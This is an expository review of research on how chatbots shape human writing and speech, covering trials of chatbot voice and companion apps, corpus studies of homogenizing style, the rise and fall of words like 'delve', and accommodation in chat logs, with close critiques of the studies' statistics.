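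Most trials of chatbot style use text, but a chatbot's voice can also convey style. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared text-based ChatGPT with versions that spoke in a neutral or an engaging voice. Their 981 participants used ChatGPT for 28 days to discuss personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

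The prompts for the two voices changed the content of the replies as well as their tone, so this trial does not isolate the effect of style either. It also had no group without a chatbot. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper that also covers OpenAI's platform data, reports 2,539 recruits. Fewer than four in ten completed the trial, which leaves about 109 people in each of the nine combinations of mode and topic.

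The paper's conclusions changed between versions. The March 2025 abstract reported that voice chatbots at first seemed to leave users less lonely and dependent than text chatbots did, but that the advantage shrank with heavy use. The current abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The statistics in the first version suggest a reason for the change. One regression lists 981 observations but has 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, which normally equals the number of rows of data minus the number of quantities estimated. Five weekly rows for each of 981 people make 4,905 rows, and subtracting nine estimated quantities gives 4,896. The analysis therefore seems to have treated each person's five rows as if they came from five different people.

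This makes results look more certain than they are. If a person's five rows were identical, the calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Chance alone produces an estimate at least one standard error from zero about a third of the time. Such an estimate would then appear to be at least 2.2 standard errors away and count as significant. Another analysis in the first version, a mixed model that allows for repeated answers from the same person, already showed no significant differences between text and the two voices.

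The trial had 327 people per mode, which gave it an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 SD between two modes. Its null result is therefore evidence against large effects of an engaging voice over four weeks, but does not rule out smaller ones.

Both versions of the abstract report that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but participants chose how much to use it. They were told to talk to it for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit, according to *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which analyses the same trial. People who were becoming lonelier for other reasons, such as a break-up in the second week, may have talked to the chatbot for longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the trial would not remove the effect of that break-up.

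Comparing the modes among heavy users causes another problem. Imagine that the text group and the voice group each contain 100 lonely people, who score 60 on a loneliness scale, and 100 others, who score 40. Neither chatbot changes anyone's loneliness. In the text group, 50 people of each kind become heavy users, and their average score is 50. The voice appeals more to lonely people, so 80 of them and 40 of the others become heavy users, and their average is 53. Heavy voice users then look lonelier than heavy text users only because a larger share of them were lonely to begin with. Usage did differ between the conditions in this trial, so this kind of distortion is a real possibility. To learn what heavy use does, researchers would have to randomly assign how many minutes each person uses the chatbot.

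### A companion app against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companionship app, or playing word games such as Wordle. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. But with 155 people completing the trial, they could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or larger.

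People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater, mostly positive impact on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52). Guingrich and Graziano conclude that seeing a chatbot as humanlike is a key step in its effect on human relationships. But they did not randomize how humanlike Replika seemed. In the control group, people who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported a greater social impact from them (a correlation of 0.33). Part of the Replika correlation may therefore arise because some people tend to give high ratings to everything.

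The trial can't isolate style, because Replika and Wordle differ in almost every respect. Its most useful feature for studying slow effects is a follow-up survey, which can show whether an effect outlasts the exposure. Four weeks after the trial, 133 participants answered questions about their social health and whether they still used the app or games. The other trials with repeated sessions in the table report no such follow-up.

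| Trial | What differed between groups | Duration | Comparison group | Main outcomes | Follow-up after exposure ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, repeated sessions | Relationship-seeking persona at five doses, topic, memory | 4 weeks, up to 21 sessions | Relationship-avoiding versions | Engagement, attachment, health, beliefs about AI | None |
| Kirk and colleagues, single session | The same | 1 session | Relationship-avoiding versions | Health, beliefs about AI, wish for companionship | About a month later |
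| Ibrahim and colleagues | Stance, with the same tone instructions | 3 weeks, 12 sessions | Neutral chatbot, challenging chatbot, no chatbot | Where people seek advice, social satisfaction, feeling understood | None reported |
| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice, and topic | 28 days, daily use | The other modes and topics | Loneliness, time with people, dependence, problematic use | None reported |
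| Guingrich and Graziano | Companion chatbot or word games | 21 days, daily use | Word games | Loneliness, social health, reported social impact | 4 weeks later |

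## Changes in writing, with and without AI help

In trials, researchers know who used a chatbot, but most evidence on writing comes from corpora, large collections of published texts whose authors rarely say whether they used AI. If a corpus became more uniform after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the cause could be carry-over, or AI could have written or edited some of the texts.

AI-written text in a corpus and changes in people's own writing can have the same effect on measured style. Suppose a style score has a variance (the square of the SD) of 1 across human-written texts. If AI then writes 20 percent of the corpus, with the same average score but half the variance, the overall variance falls to 0.9, although nobody's own writing has changed. The variance also falls to about 0.9 if nobody uses AI but every writer's score moves 5 percent closer to the average.

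AI text can also make a corpus more varied. If AI writes a share a of the texts, the overall variance is

(1 − a)H + aA + a(1 − a)d²,

where H is the variance of the human texts, A is the variance of the AI texts, and d is the difference between their averages. If the AI texts in the example scored 1 SD higher than the human ones, the variance would rise to 1.06, because the corpus would contain two clusters. Once AI wrote 80 percent of the texts, it would fall to 0.76. Steady or growing variety therefore doesn't show that AI has had no effect.

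### Complexity before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind, covering more than 880,000 texts. It comes from the University of Southern California group that wrote the review of homogenization cited in the first section, and Nature Human Behaviour published it in August 2026. To look for changes over time, the group used 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, 379,583 local news articles from the website Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv.

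The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity. Four concern vocabulary: the number of different words divided by the total number of words, the number of words that occur only once, the chance that two randomly chosen words are the same, and how unpredictable the word choice is. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. The researchers calculated the variance of each measure across each month's texts, then averaged the five results.

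The measures cover only part of what style means here, leaving out warmth, hedging and layout. Length may also affect the result, because a long text repeats more words than a short one. If texts became more alike in length, some of their complexity scores would converge too.

Sourati and colleagues fitted the monthly variances with a line that could jump at ChatGPT's release and change slope afterwards. In all three corpora, variance began to fall or fell faster after the release. In the arXiv abstracts, it had been falling since 2018 and then fell nearly three times as fast. Only Patch showed a significant immediate drop, which is puzzling because people need time to adopt a new tool and more time to absorb its style. A change in who wrote for Patch or how its editors worked could also have caused it.

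The researchers also tested whether AI use in earlier months helped predict the variance beyond what the variance's own history predicted. It did for arXiv (p = .036) and Reddit (p = .002), but not for Patch (p = .114). The Reddit result is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the model used 20 months of history for each series and so had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 monthly observations.

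To estimate AI use, the team used Binoculars, a program that flags text as AI-written if it is unusually predictable to a language model. It works best on text written mostly by AI. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) had GPT-4o-mini revise real arXiv abstracts and found no significant change in the abstracts' Binoculars scores. The estimate for arXiv may therefore miss much of the ordinary use of AI to polish drafts.

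The study gives good evidence that writing in these corpora became more uniform in complexity, and weaker evidence that AI caused this. It can't show carry-over, because the monthly figures combine assisted and unassisted texts. Excluding the texts that Binoculars flags would not solve the problem, since many of the remaining texts could be human drafts that AI had edited.

### Richer vocabulary, more similar ideas

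*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening in the AI Era* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within and across essays. Three controlled experiments showed that AI use can cause this pattern. Varied words tend to accompany varied ideas in human writing, but this link was weaker or reversed in LLM writing. Raters found the later essays more creative because of their richer vocabulary.

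Texts can each use more varied words while becoming more alike as a group, so the rise in word variety need not contradict the findings of Sourati and colleagues. Suppose three applicants write essays with 40, 50 and 60 different words per 100, and with ChatGPT's help they use 58, 60 and 62. The average rises from 50 to 60, but the gap between the highest and lowest shrinks from 20 to 4. Sourati and colleagues' data fit this pattern, since the averages of their complexity measures rose while the variances fell.

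Academic papers show a similar rise in word variety. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. It used several measures of vocabulary because the simplest, the number of different words divided by the total, falls as a text gets longer. Another measure is the average number of words a text runs before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. In the first 1,500 words of each paper, this measure rose by 18.9 percent between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026.

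To test whether papers were becoming more alike, Kosch and colleagues measured the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. Years with more or longer papers would show more shared phrases for that reason alone, so the team compared 25 papers per year, used only the first 2,000 words of each, and averaged over 60 random samples. The share was about 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020, between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and 0.39 percent again in 2026.

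An earlier version of this analysis misleadingly showed a decline in shared phrases because many of the texts still contained the publisher's copyright notice, which was far more common in some years than in others. Small changes in a corpus can easily come from how researchers extracted the text.

| Question | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does a text use many different words? | Share of different words, or words before repetition sets in | Rose in college essays and CHI papers |
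| Do texts differ in complexity? | Variance of complexity scores across texts | Fell in Reddit stories, Patch articles and arXiv abstracts |
| Do texts share phrases? | Share of four-word phrases found in several texts | Rose slightly in CHI papers from 2021, back to normal in 2026 |
| Do texts express different ideas? | Distance between texts on a map of meaning | Fell in college essays |

Genre may also explain some of the differences. College applicants choose what part of their lives to write about, so a chatbot can steer many of them towards the same few themes. A reporter covering a council meeting or a researcher describing an experiment has less choice about content. An applicant who wants to impress may also keep rare words that an editor would remove.

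Like the other corpus studies, the applicant study compares different people before and after ChatGPT. Its experiments show what happens when people write with AI. Neither part shows how the applicants would write without AI a year later, for example in a letter to a friend.

### Edits that change the meaning

Sourati and colleagues tested whether AI editing changes a text's style without changing its meaning. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, using neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The variance in complexity fell significantly, by as much as half, in ten of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and corpus in the main results table. It fell in another, but not significantly, and rose by about a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

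The researchers used text embeddings to compare the meanings of the original and rewritten texts. Across all datasets, 87 percent of the rewritten texts had a similarity above 0.95 to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Four members of the team also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts and nearly always found only minor differences in information.

The rewriting also weakened clues to who had written a text. In speeches from the US Congress, a classifier's score for guessing the speaker's age group fell from 0.351 to 0.260, close to the 0.244 expected from random guessing. However, the team trained the classifiers on original texts and applied them to rewritten ones, so some clues may have survived in a form that the classifiers had not learned to recognise.

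*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes in meaning. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, each of which the student had revised after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave three LLMs the original drafts and the experts' comments, then compared the LLMs' revisions with the students'. The students' changes in meaning were small and went in many directions, while the LLMs' changes were larger and mostly went in the same direction.

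The LLMs changed the meaning even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The LLMs also changed the style when asked to make minimal edits, using 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns and 40 to 87 percent more adjectives than the drafts.

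The experts' comments may have prompted some changes in content, but the students received the same comments and changed less than the LLMs did. Without the comments, the LLMs changed the emotional language even more.

The two teams' results are compatible. Reversing one reason barely changes the words in an essay, so a similarity score can stay high even when the argument no longer makes sense. Stories also have no thesis to reverse. "Meaning largely preserved" therefore fairly describes the average rewrite, but it is too weak a standard for attributing an effect to style alone.

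Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 randomly chosen participants access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those participants let it write a large part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people without access. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them.

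The researchers randomized access to the LLM, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the LLM write, and might have written a neutral essay without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would remove this selection bias. But if only half of the first group let the LLM write, the average effect would be half as large, and detecting it would take four times as many people.

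Outside the laboratory, Abdulhai and colleagues looked at 18,000 peer reviews for a major machine learning conference. They chose papers with one review that a detector classified as human and one classified as LLM-generated. The LLM-generated reviews put less weight on clarity and significance, and gave scores a full point higher on average. The quality of the papers can't explain the difference in emphasis, because both reviews concerned the same paper. Reviewers who delegate their work may have different standards from those who don't, but whatever the cause, the reviews differ in their judgments as well as their prose. A researcher who later writes more like the LLM-generated reviews could have learned from their content or from their style.

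### Changes that began before chatbots

Comparing texts from just before and just after 2022 can make an older trend look like an effect of AI. In the CHI papers, the share of long words began to climb in 2021 and the average word length in 2022. The first CHI papers that authors could have written with ChatGPT were those they submitted in September 2023 for CHI 2024, so something else must have started both increases.

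But most of the rise came later. The median word length was 5.3 letters in 2020, 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. Kosch and colleagues found that the change between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026 was larger than any of the 37 earlier changes of the same kind. They conclude that LLMs accelerated a shift already under way.

A change of topic can't fully explain this shift. Kosch and colleagues trained a classifier on the frequencies of 157 words such as "of", "this" and "while", which carry little information about a paper's subject. The classifier would put a paper from 2021–2023 and one from 2024–2026 in the right order 86 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers split the papers from 2011 to 2016 the same way, the figure was 58 percent.

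Two of the features from the first section did not change. Hedges went from 95.9 to 97.8 per 10,000 words, a difference that could be due to chance. The variation in sentence length, relative to the average length, stayed at 0.54. These academics had therefore not adopted a more hedged or more even style, at least in their published papers. This may not apply to other people, since academics already hedge a great deal.

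The conference also grew from 637 papers in 2022 to 1,703 in 2026, so many of the later papers probably came from new authors. Following the same authors over time would separate changes in their writing from the effect of new authors joining, but it would not show whether they wrote the later papers without AI help.

Traces of authors' native languages began to fade even earlier. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two models to identify an author's native language from a paper's abstract. They tested the models on 400 abstracts from each of three periods, divided equally among eight groups of authors, including British and American English speakers. Utami and Sasano inferred the authors' backgrounds from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong.

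The better model identified 72.8 percent of the authors correctly for papers up to 2015 and 63.3 percent for papers from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy fell most between the first period and the second, 2016–2022, when neural machine translation became widely available. The further drop after 2022 was not significant for either model.

With 400 abstracts per period, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 9 percentage points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so it could have missed a substantial effect of LLMs. When Utami and Sasano had recent LLMs rewrite the abstracts, the models' performance fell by more than it had between the periods. Heavier use of AI could therefore erase much of what remains, even if no author's unassisted English changes.

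### The rise and fall of "delve"

A more direct way to look for chatbots' influence is to count the words they favour. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) extended this method beyond English. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones.

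Juzek then took the 20 most overused words in each language and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, their frequency rose 15.1 percent on average, while words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5 percent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Their frequency rose 25.5 percent in English but fell 33.2 percent in Persian.

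The comparison words make it unlikely that a general change in the news explains the average rise. But the mix of news sites in the corpus changes from year to year, and Juzek could not control for this. The rise also doesn't show that news writing became more uniform, because the differences between newspapers grow if a rare word becomes common in only some of them.

Juzek suggests that people may come to prefer these words because they see them so often in chatbot conversations and AI-assisted texts. That would be carry-over, but journalists who paste or lightly edit AI text would produce the same counts.

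The history of "delve" is a clue to how far such words have become habits. Geng and Trotta counted words in nearly 1.3 million arXiv abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several other words became much more common after ChatGPT's release. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly identified some of these words as signs of AI writing, and those words soon began to appear less often. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses unusually often, kept becoming more common.

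A new model that used different words could also have caused the fall, and other researchers have pointed to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. Geng and Trotta argue that the effect of a new model would have come later. They think writers began to avoid words that could arouse suspicion, either by editing AI text or choosing different output. "Significant" was already so common in scientific writing that few readers would suspect it.

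The CHI papers, which run two years longer, show how complete the reversal was. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Papers that never mentioned language models used "delve" nearly as often in 2024 as those that did (0.59 against 0.76), so the peak did not come from researchers quoting chatbots.

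Use of "delve" returned to its old level within two years, which probably wouldn't have happened if thousands of authors had absorbed the word into their own vocabulary. Authors might still say it in conversation and delete it from their papers, but the simplest explanation is that most of the extra uses came from AI text. The continued rise of "underscore" and "significant" is harder to interpret, because it is consistent with both growing use of AI and a habit that authors don't notice and therefore don't correct.

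These reversals also make lists of AI words unreliable for measuring trends. Of 17 words on one published list, 11 had more than doubled in CHI papers by 2024, but only 6 were still at that level in 2026. A researcher who relied on the list might conclude that authors had stopped using AI, even though they had only dropped its best-known words.

### Writing after the AI is gone

To detect carry-over, researchers have to take the AI away and see what remains. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, offer a mathematical model of what might happen. In its simplest version, an author's style after each interaction with an LLM is

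p(t+1) = (1 − α)p(t) + α[(1 − λ)r + λq].

Here p is how often the author uses various stylistic features, r is the style the author prefers, and q is the style of the LLM. λ is the strength of the pressure to conform, and α is how fast the author adapts.

This is the accumulation equation from the third section in another form. The effect is now the distance between the author's current and preferred styles, and the fraction that remains after each step is ρ = 1 − α. The effect approaches a ceiling of λ(q − r). If the pressure to conform is the same for everyone, differences between authors shrink by a fraction λ. When λ is 0.5, they halve, as they did for the five imaginary writers in the first section.

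Retraining the LLM on the writers' texts would change the style they converge on, but not how close together they end up. Chatbots that adapt to each user could preserve more of the differences between writers. If writers stop using the LLM, λ becomes 0 and they drift back to their preferred styles. These are predictions from equations and simulations, and the values of α and λ for real people are unknown.

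Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, ran one of the few experiments that can test whether convergence lasts. They randomly assigned 31 students to use ChatGPT and 30 to work alone. Each day for a week, participants had three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and then proposed improvements to a product. The ChatGPT group had GPT-4's help on days 2 to 6 but worked without it on days 1 and 7. In a follow-up survey about a month later, participants again listed uses for an object, without AI.

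ChatGPT made the first group's ideas more creative while the group was using it, but most of this advantage disappeared on day 7. The similarity between participants' ideas did not follow the same pattern. The table shows the average similarity for the lists of uses, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

| | Day 1, no AI | Days 2–6 | Day 7, no AI | Day 30, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
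| Control group | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Difference | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the convergence persisted, and the difference on day 30 was statistically significant (p ≤ .001). But the difference doubled between day 7 and day 30, which a steadily fading effect would not do. The object changed from day to day, and it strongly affects similarity. In the control group, which used no AI, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 between days 2 and 6. The larger difference on day 30 may therefore reflect that day's object, a sponge.

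The small sample is a more serious problem. By the formula in the third section, two groups of 30 people give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between their averages, on something measured for each person, only if it is at least 0.72 SD. Similarity is measured between pairs of people. A group of 31 forms 465 pairs, but these are not independent, because each person belongs to 30 of them. If the significance test treated them as independent, a few participants with conventional ideas could make the result look far more certain than it was.

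The preprint is also inconsistent about creativity on day 30. The text reports no significant difference in novelty, but one table lists a significant one (p = .038). The final test was a survey rather than a laboratory session, which would have made it harder to ensure that nobody used ChatGPT. Even a few participants who did could have raised their group's similarity.

A larger body of research also finds that AI makes ideas more alike while people use it. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people working with AI to people working alone, and found a small but significant loss of diversity with AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports a loss of 0.33 SD. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026)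 reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport.

A few of the 19 studies gave participants a new task after they had used AI, and the loss of diversity carried over to that task. De Rooij and Biskjaer told Dolan that this evidence is preliminary. They compare the general effect to fixation, in which seeing an example makes it harder to think of anything else.

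Fixation on an idea is an effect of content. A student who learned from ChatGPT that a brick can serve as a bookend may suggest it again a month later without any change in writing style. Liu and colleagues also counted strings of characters shared by participants' answers, which comes closer to measuring wording. On day 30, the ChatGPT group shared more of these strings than the control group, 2.34 against 1.45 on average. But two people who both propose a bookend will both write "bookend", so this difference may also come from shared ideas. To isolate style, researchers would have to compare how participants express the same idea, for instance by having them all describe the same picture before and after weeks of AI use.

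## Changes in speech and in conversations with chatbots

If words that ChatGPT overuses become more common in spontaneous speech, that is better evidence that people have picked them up from ChatGPT than the same rise in published texts would be, because authors can paste ChatGPT's sentences into their writing.

However, much recorded speech is not spontaneous. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues) compared more than 30,000 papers with 1,000 talks from machine learning conferences and found that words such as "significant" had become more common in both. Speakers often write such talks in advance, perhaps with a chatbot's help. Podcast hosts also read out advertisements, introductions and prepared questions. A guest may also say "delve" only to joke about chatbots using it, which does not show that the guest has adopted the word.

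### Words in talks and podcasts

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest of these studies, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*. They analysed 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, then turned to podcasts, where speech is less often scripted. They first collected 771,591 transcribed episodes. For a revised version in July 2026, they gathered a larger set and screened it more strictly, leaving 824,634 episodes.

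Each episode had to include at least two speakers and four exchanges within a ten-minute slice. Three people rated 399 episodes for spontaneity by listening for repetitions, self-corrections and fillers such as "um". The team trained a classifier on these ratings and used it to remove scripted dialogue. The classifier was about 90 percent accurate.

To find the words that ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models edit scientific abstracts with instructions such as "Please polish this text". A word's score is

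ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the share of edited texts that contain the word and p₀ is the share of original texts that do. A word that appears in 1 of 1,000 originals and 52 of 1,000 edited versions scores 4. "Delve" scored above 4, more than any other word.

Use of "delve" could have changed after November 2022 even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. To estimate what would have happened, Yakura and colleagues built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT should not have affected:

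ŷ(t) = w₁y₁(t) + w₂y₂(t) + … + w₁₀₀y₁₀₀(t).

Here y₁(t) is the logarithm of the share of episodes in month t that contain the first comparison word. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The researchers chose them so that the mix followed "delve" as closely as possible over the six years before the release. The estimated effect is the gap between "delve" and the mix after the release.

The team chose comparison words that the GPT models used about as often as people did. It also excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If speakers began to say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, and a comparison mix that included it would exaggerate the effect.

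Some gap would appear by chance, so the researchers ran a placebo test. They treated each of the 100 comparison words as if ChatGPT had affected it, built a mix for it from the others, and divided the size of the gap after the release by its size before. "Delve" had the largest ratio of all 101 words. A word picked at random would come first one time in 101, which gives p = 0.010. The test on the academic talks gave the same p-value.

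With 100 comparison words, this is the lowest p-value the test can produce, so it doesn't show whether "delve" came first narrowly or by a wide margin. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) explains that the test becomes powerless when the comparison group is too small. Yakura and colleagues also tried a version with ten comparison words, in which even first place gives p = 0.091, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

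The table shows how far the use of "delve" in podcasts was above or below its synthetic control.

| Subject | 13 to 18 months after the release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (p = 0.010) | −15% |
| Education | +32% (p = 0.06) | −11% |
| Business | +31% (p = 0.04) | −30% |
| Sports | −7% | – |
| Mixed sample of subjects | +9% | −35% (p = 0.05) |

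The rise was clearest where people were most likely to adopt ChatGPT early or read AI-assisted texts. The team dropped religious podcasts after the first collection because only 16.2 percent of those episodes contained enough dialogue.

Yakura and colleagues also tested 3,535 words in the science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 with the highest scores, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them clearly. Annual growth for these 36 words increased by an average of about 7 percentage points after the release, compared with 3 points for the top tenth of words and 1 point for the whole vocabulary, so the words that GPT models favoured most also changed most. The researchers also report that the top words peaked at a median of about 50 percent above the control, but chance fluctuations tend to raise this figure because it uses each word's highest point.

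"Underscore", the word with the second-highest score, spread quickly in CHI papers but became less common in podcasts. If academics had absorbed the word, they would probably have started saying it too. The contrast suggests that much of the rise in the papers came from AI-written text, although podcasters and CHI authors are different groups.

"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common in podcasts, but "delve" fell below its synthetic control from 2024. Forgetting alone would have returned it only to its old level. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began avoiding the word and that newer models use it less, which researchers have also proposed to explain its fall in scientific abstracts. These explanations fit the mixed sample less well, because "delve" rose by only 9 percent there and then ended up 35 percent below the control. The control may have been unreliable by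 then, more than three years after the period used to fit it.

### The same podcasts before and after ChatGPT

Yakura and colleagues sampled different podcasts over time, so part of the change could come from new shows with different hosts. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) avoided this problem by taking equal numbers of episodes from each of 17 science and technology podcasts, before and after 2022. The 1,326 episodes contain 22.1 million words of mostly unscripted speech.

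The study used a list of 34 words that earlier research had linked to AI, 20 of which occurred in the podcasts. Use of these words rose by about 23 percent on average. Use of 87 synonyms rose by 3 percent, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups is about 2.9 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

The change in use varied widely from word to word. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" fell by 25 percent and "realm" by 18 percent. The significance test for the group allows for chance in how often people said each word, but not for these differences between words. An average that counts every word equally gives a rise of 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 50 percent. The rise therefore probably isn't confined to the words on the list, but its size is uncertain.

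"Delve" rose by 47 percent, close to the 44 percent that Yakura and colleagues found. The word was so rare, with roughly 30 uses before 2022 and 50 after, that the change was not significant. "Align" also became more common, but Anderson and colleagues note that people had begun to talk more about aligning AI with human values, which is a change of topic.

Equal numbers of episodes contained unequal amounts of speech. The *Lex Fridman* podcast supplied 21 percent of the words before 2022 and 31 percent after, because its episodes got longer. If its host or guests already favoured some of the listed words, those words would appear to spread even if nobody's speech had changed. Comparing each podcast only with itself would remove this effect.

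Anderson and colleagues also note that many AI-associated words were already becoming more common in writing before 2022. Their study compares only two periods, so it can't distinguish a jump after ChatGPT's release from a steady trend. The periods are about four years apart, so a word whose use had grown by 5.3 percent a year since 2019 would show the same 23 percent rise. In that case, ChatGPT may have reproduced a trend that was already under way, and possibly accelerated it.

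The larger study, by Yakura and colleagues, has better evidence on timing. They repeated their analysis of the top words as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months. On average, growth did not accelerate after these false dates, so a long-running trend is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

### Other explanations for the rise

A small amount of scripted speech could greatly affect these results, because "delve" is rare. Anderson and colleagues found about three uses per million words before 2022. The episodes in the larger study average 54 minutes, or about 8,000 words at an ordinary speaking rate. At that frequency, about 2.4 percent of episodes would contain "delve", and a 44 percent rise would mean about one more episode in every hundred.

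The classifier judged spontaneity from the middle of each episode, but the word counts seem to cover whole episodes, including introductions. A host who reads an AI-written opening such as "Today we delve into black holes" adds one episode to the count, even if the rest is spontaneous. If this happened in one episode in a hundred, it could account for the entire rise. Counting only the words in the middle of each episode would be a simple check.

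The synthetic control also compares words rather than people, so it can't show which speakers used ChatGPT, how often, or whether they said "delve" before. A podcaster who picked up the word from a colleague or a newspaper counts the same as one who talks to ChatGPT every day. This is partly an advantage when estimating the effect on a population, because the estimate includes spillover. But the method can't show whether people with more exposure changed more, which would be one of the most convincing signs of a causal effect.

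Topics and fashions also change the words people use. In the podcast data, "pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer after 2022 while "gpu" and "python" became more common, and none of these changes came from ChatGPT's style. "Delve" and "meticulous" have no obvious connection to any topic, so a change in topics is less likely to explain changes in their use.

A fashion for formal or promotional language is harder to rule out. It would affect "boast", "showcase" and "meticulous" together but leave most of the neutral comparison words unchanged, so the placebo test would not detect it. The synonyms in the smaller study are a better check, because "examine" and "investigate" are about as formal as "delve", and a general move towards formal speech should have made them more common too.

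Neither study followed individual speakers. Together they make it likely that ChatGPT's release affected the vocabulary of science and technology podcasts, but because of the scripted introductions, it is unclear how much of the effect was carry-over.

As with news writing, the spread of a word doesn't show that speech became more uniform. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) applies a theory of language change in which speakers select from a pool of competing words and constructions. Under this theory, speech becomes more uniform only if speakers use a narrower range of alternatives. If they start using "delve" alongside "explore" and "examine", their vocabulary becomes more varied. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer in podcasts, so there is no sign yet that the new words are displacing others.

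### Accommodation in chat logs

Unlike podcasts, chat logs record what the chatbot wrote just before each of the user's messages, so they can show accommodation as it happens. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) used WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 whose users agreed to share them. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations of two to ten exchanges in each of eight languages.

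The study measures how much more often B uses a type of word when replying to a message from A that contains it:

P(B uses it | A has just used it) − P(B uses it).

If users write a negation such as "not" in 40 percent of all messages, but in 48 percent of those that follow a chatbot reply containing a negation, they score .08. Blevins calculated scores for nine kinds of function word, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions, and for the 100 most common nouns, and used two collections of English conversations between people as comparisons.

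| Who adapts to whom | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to its user | .068 | .442 |
| User to ChatGPT | .035 | .141 |
| Speakers in everyday dialogues | .036 | .132 |
| Person asking for technical help | .022 | .104 |
| Person giving technical help | .020 | .103 |

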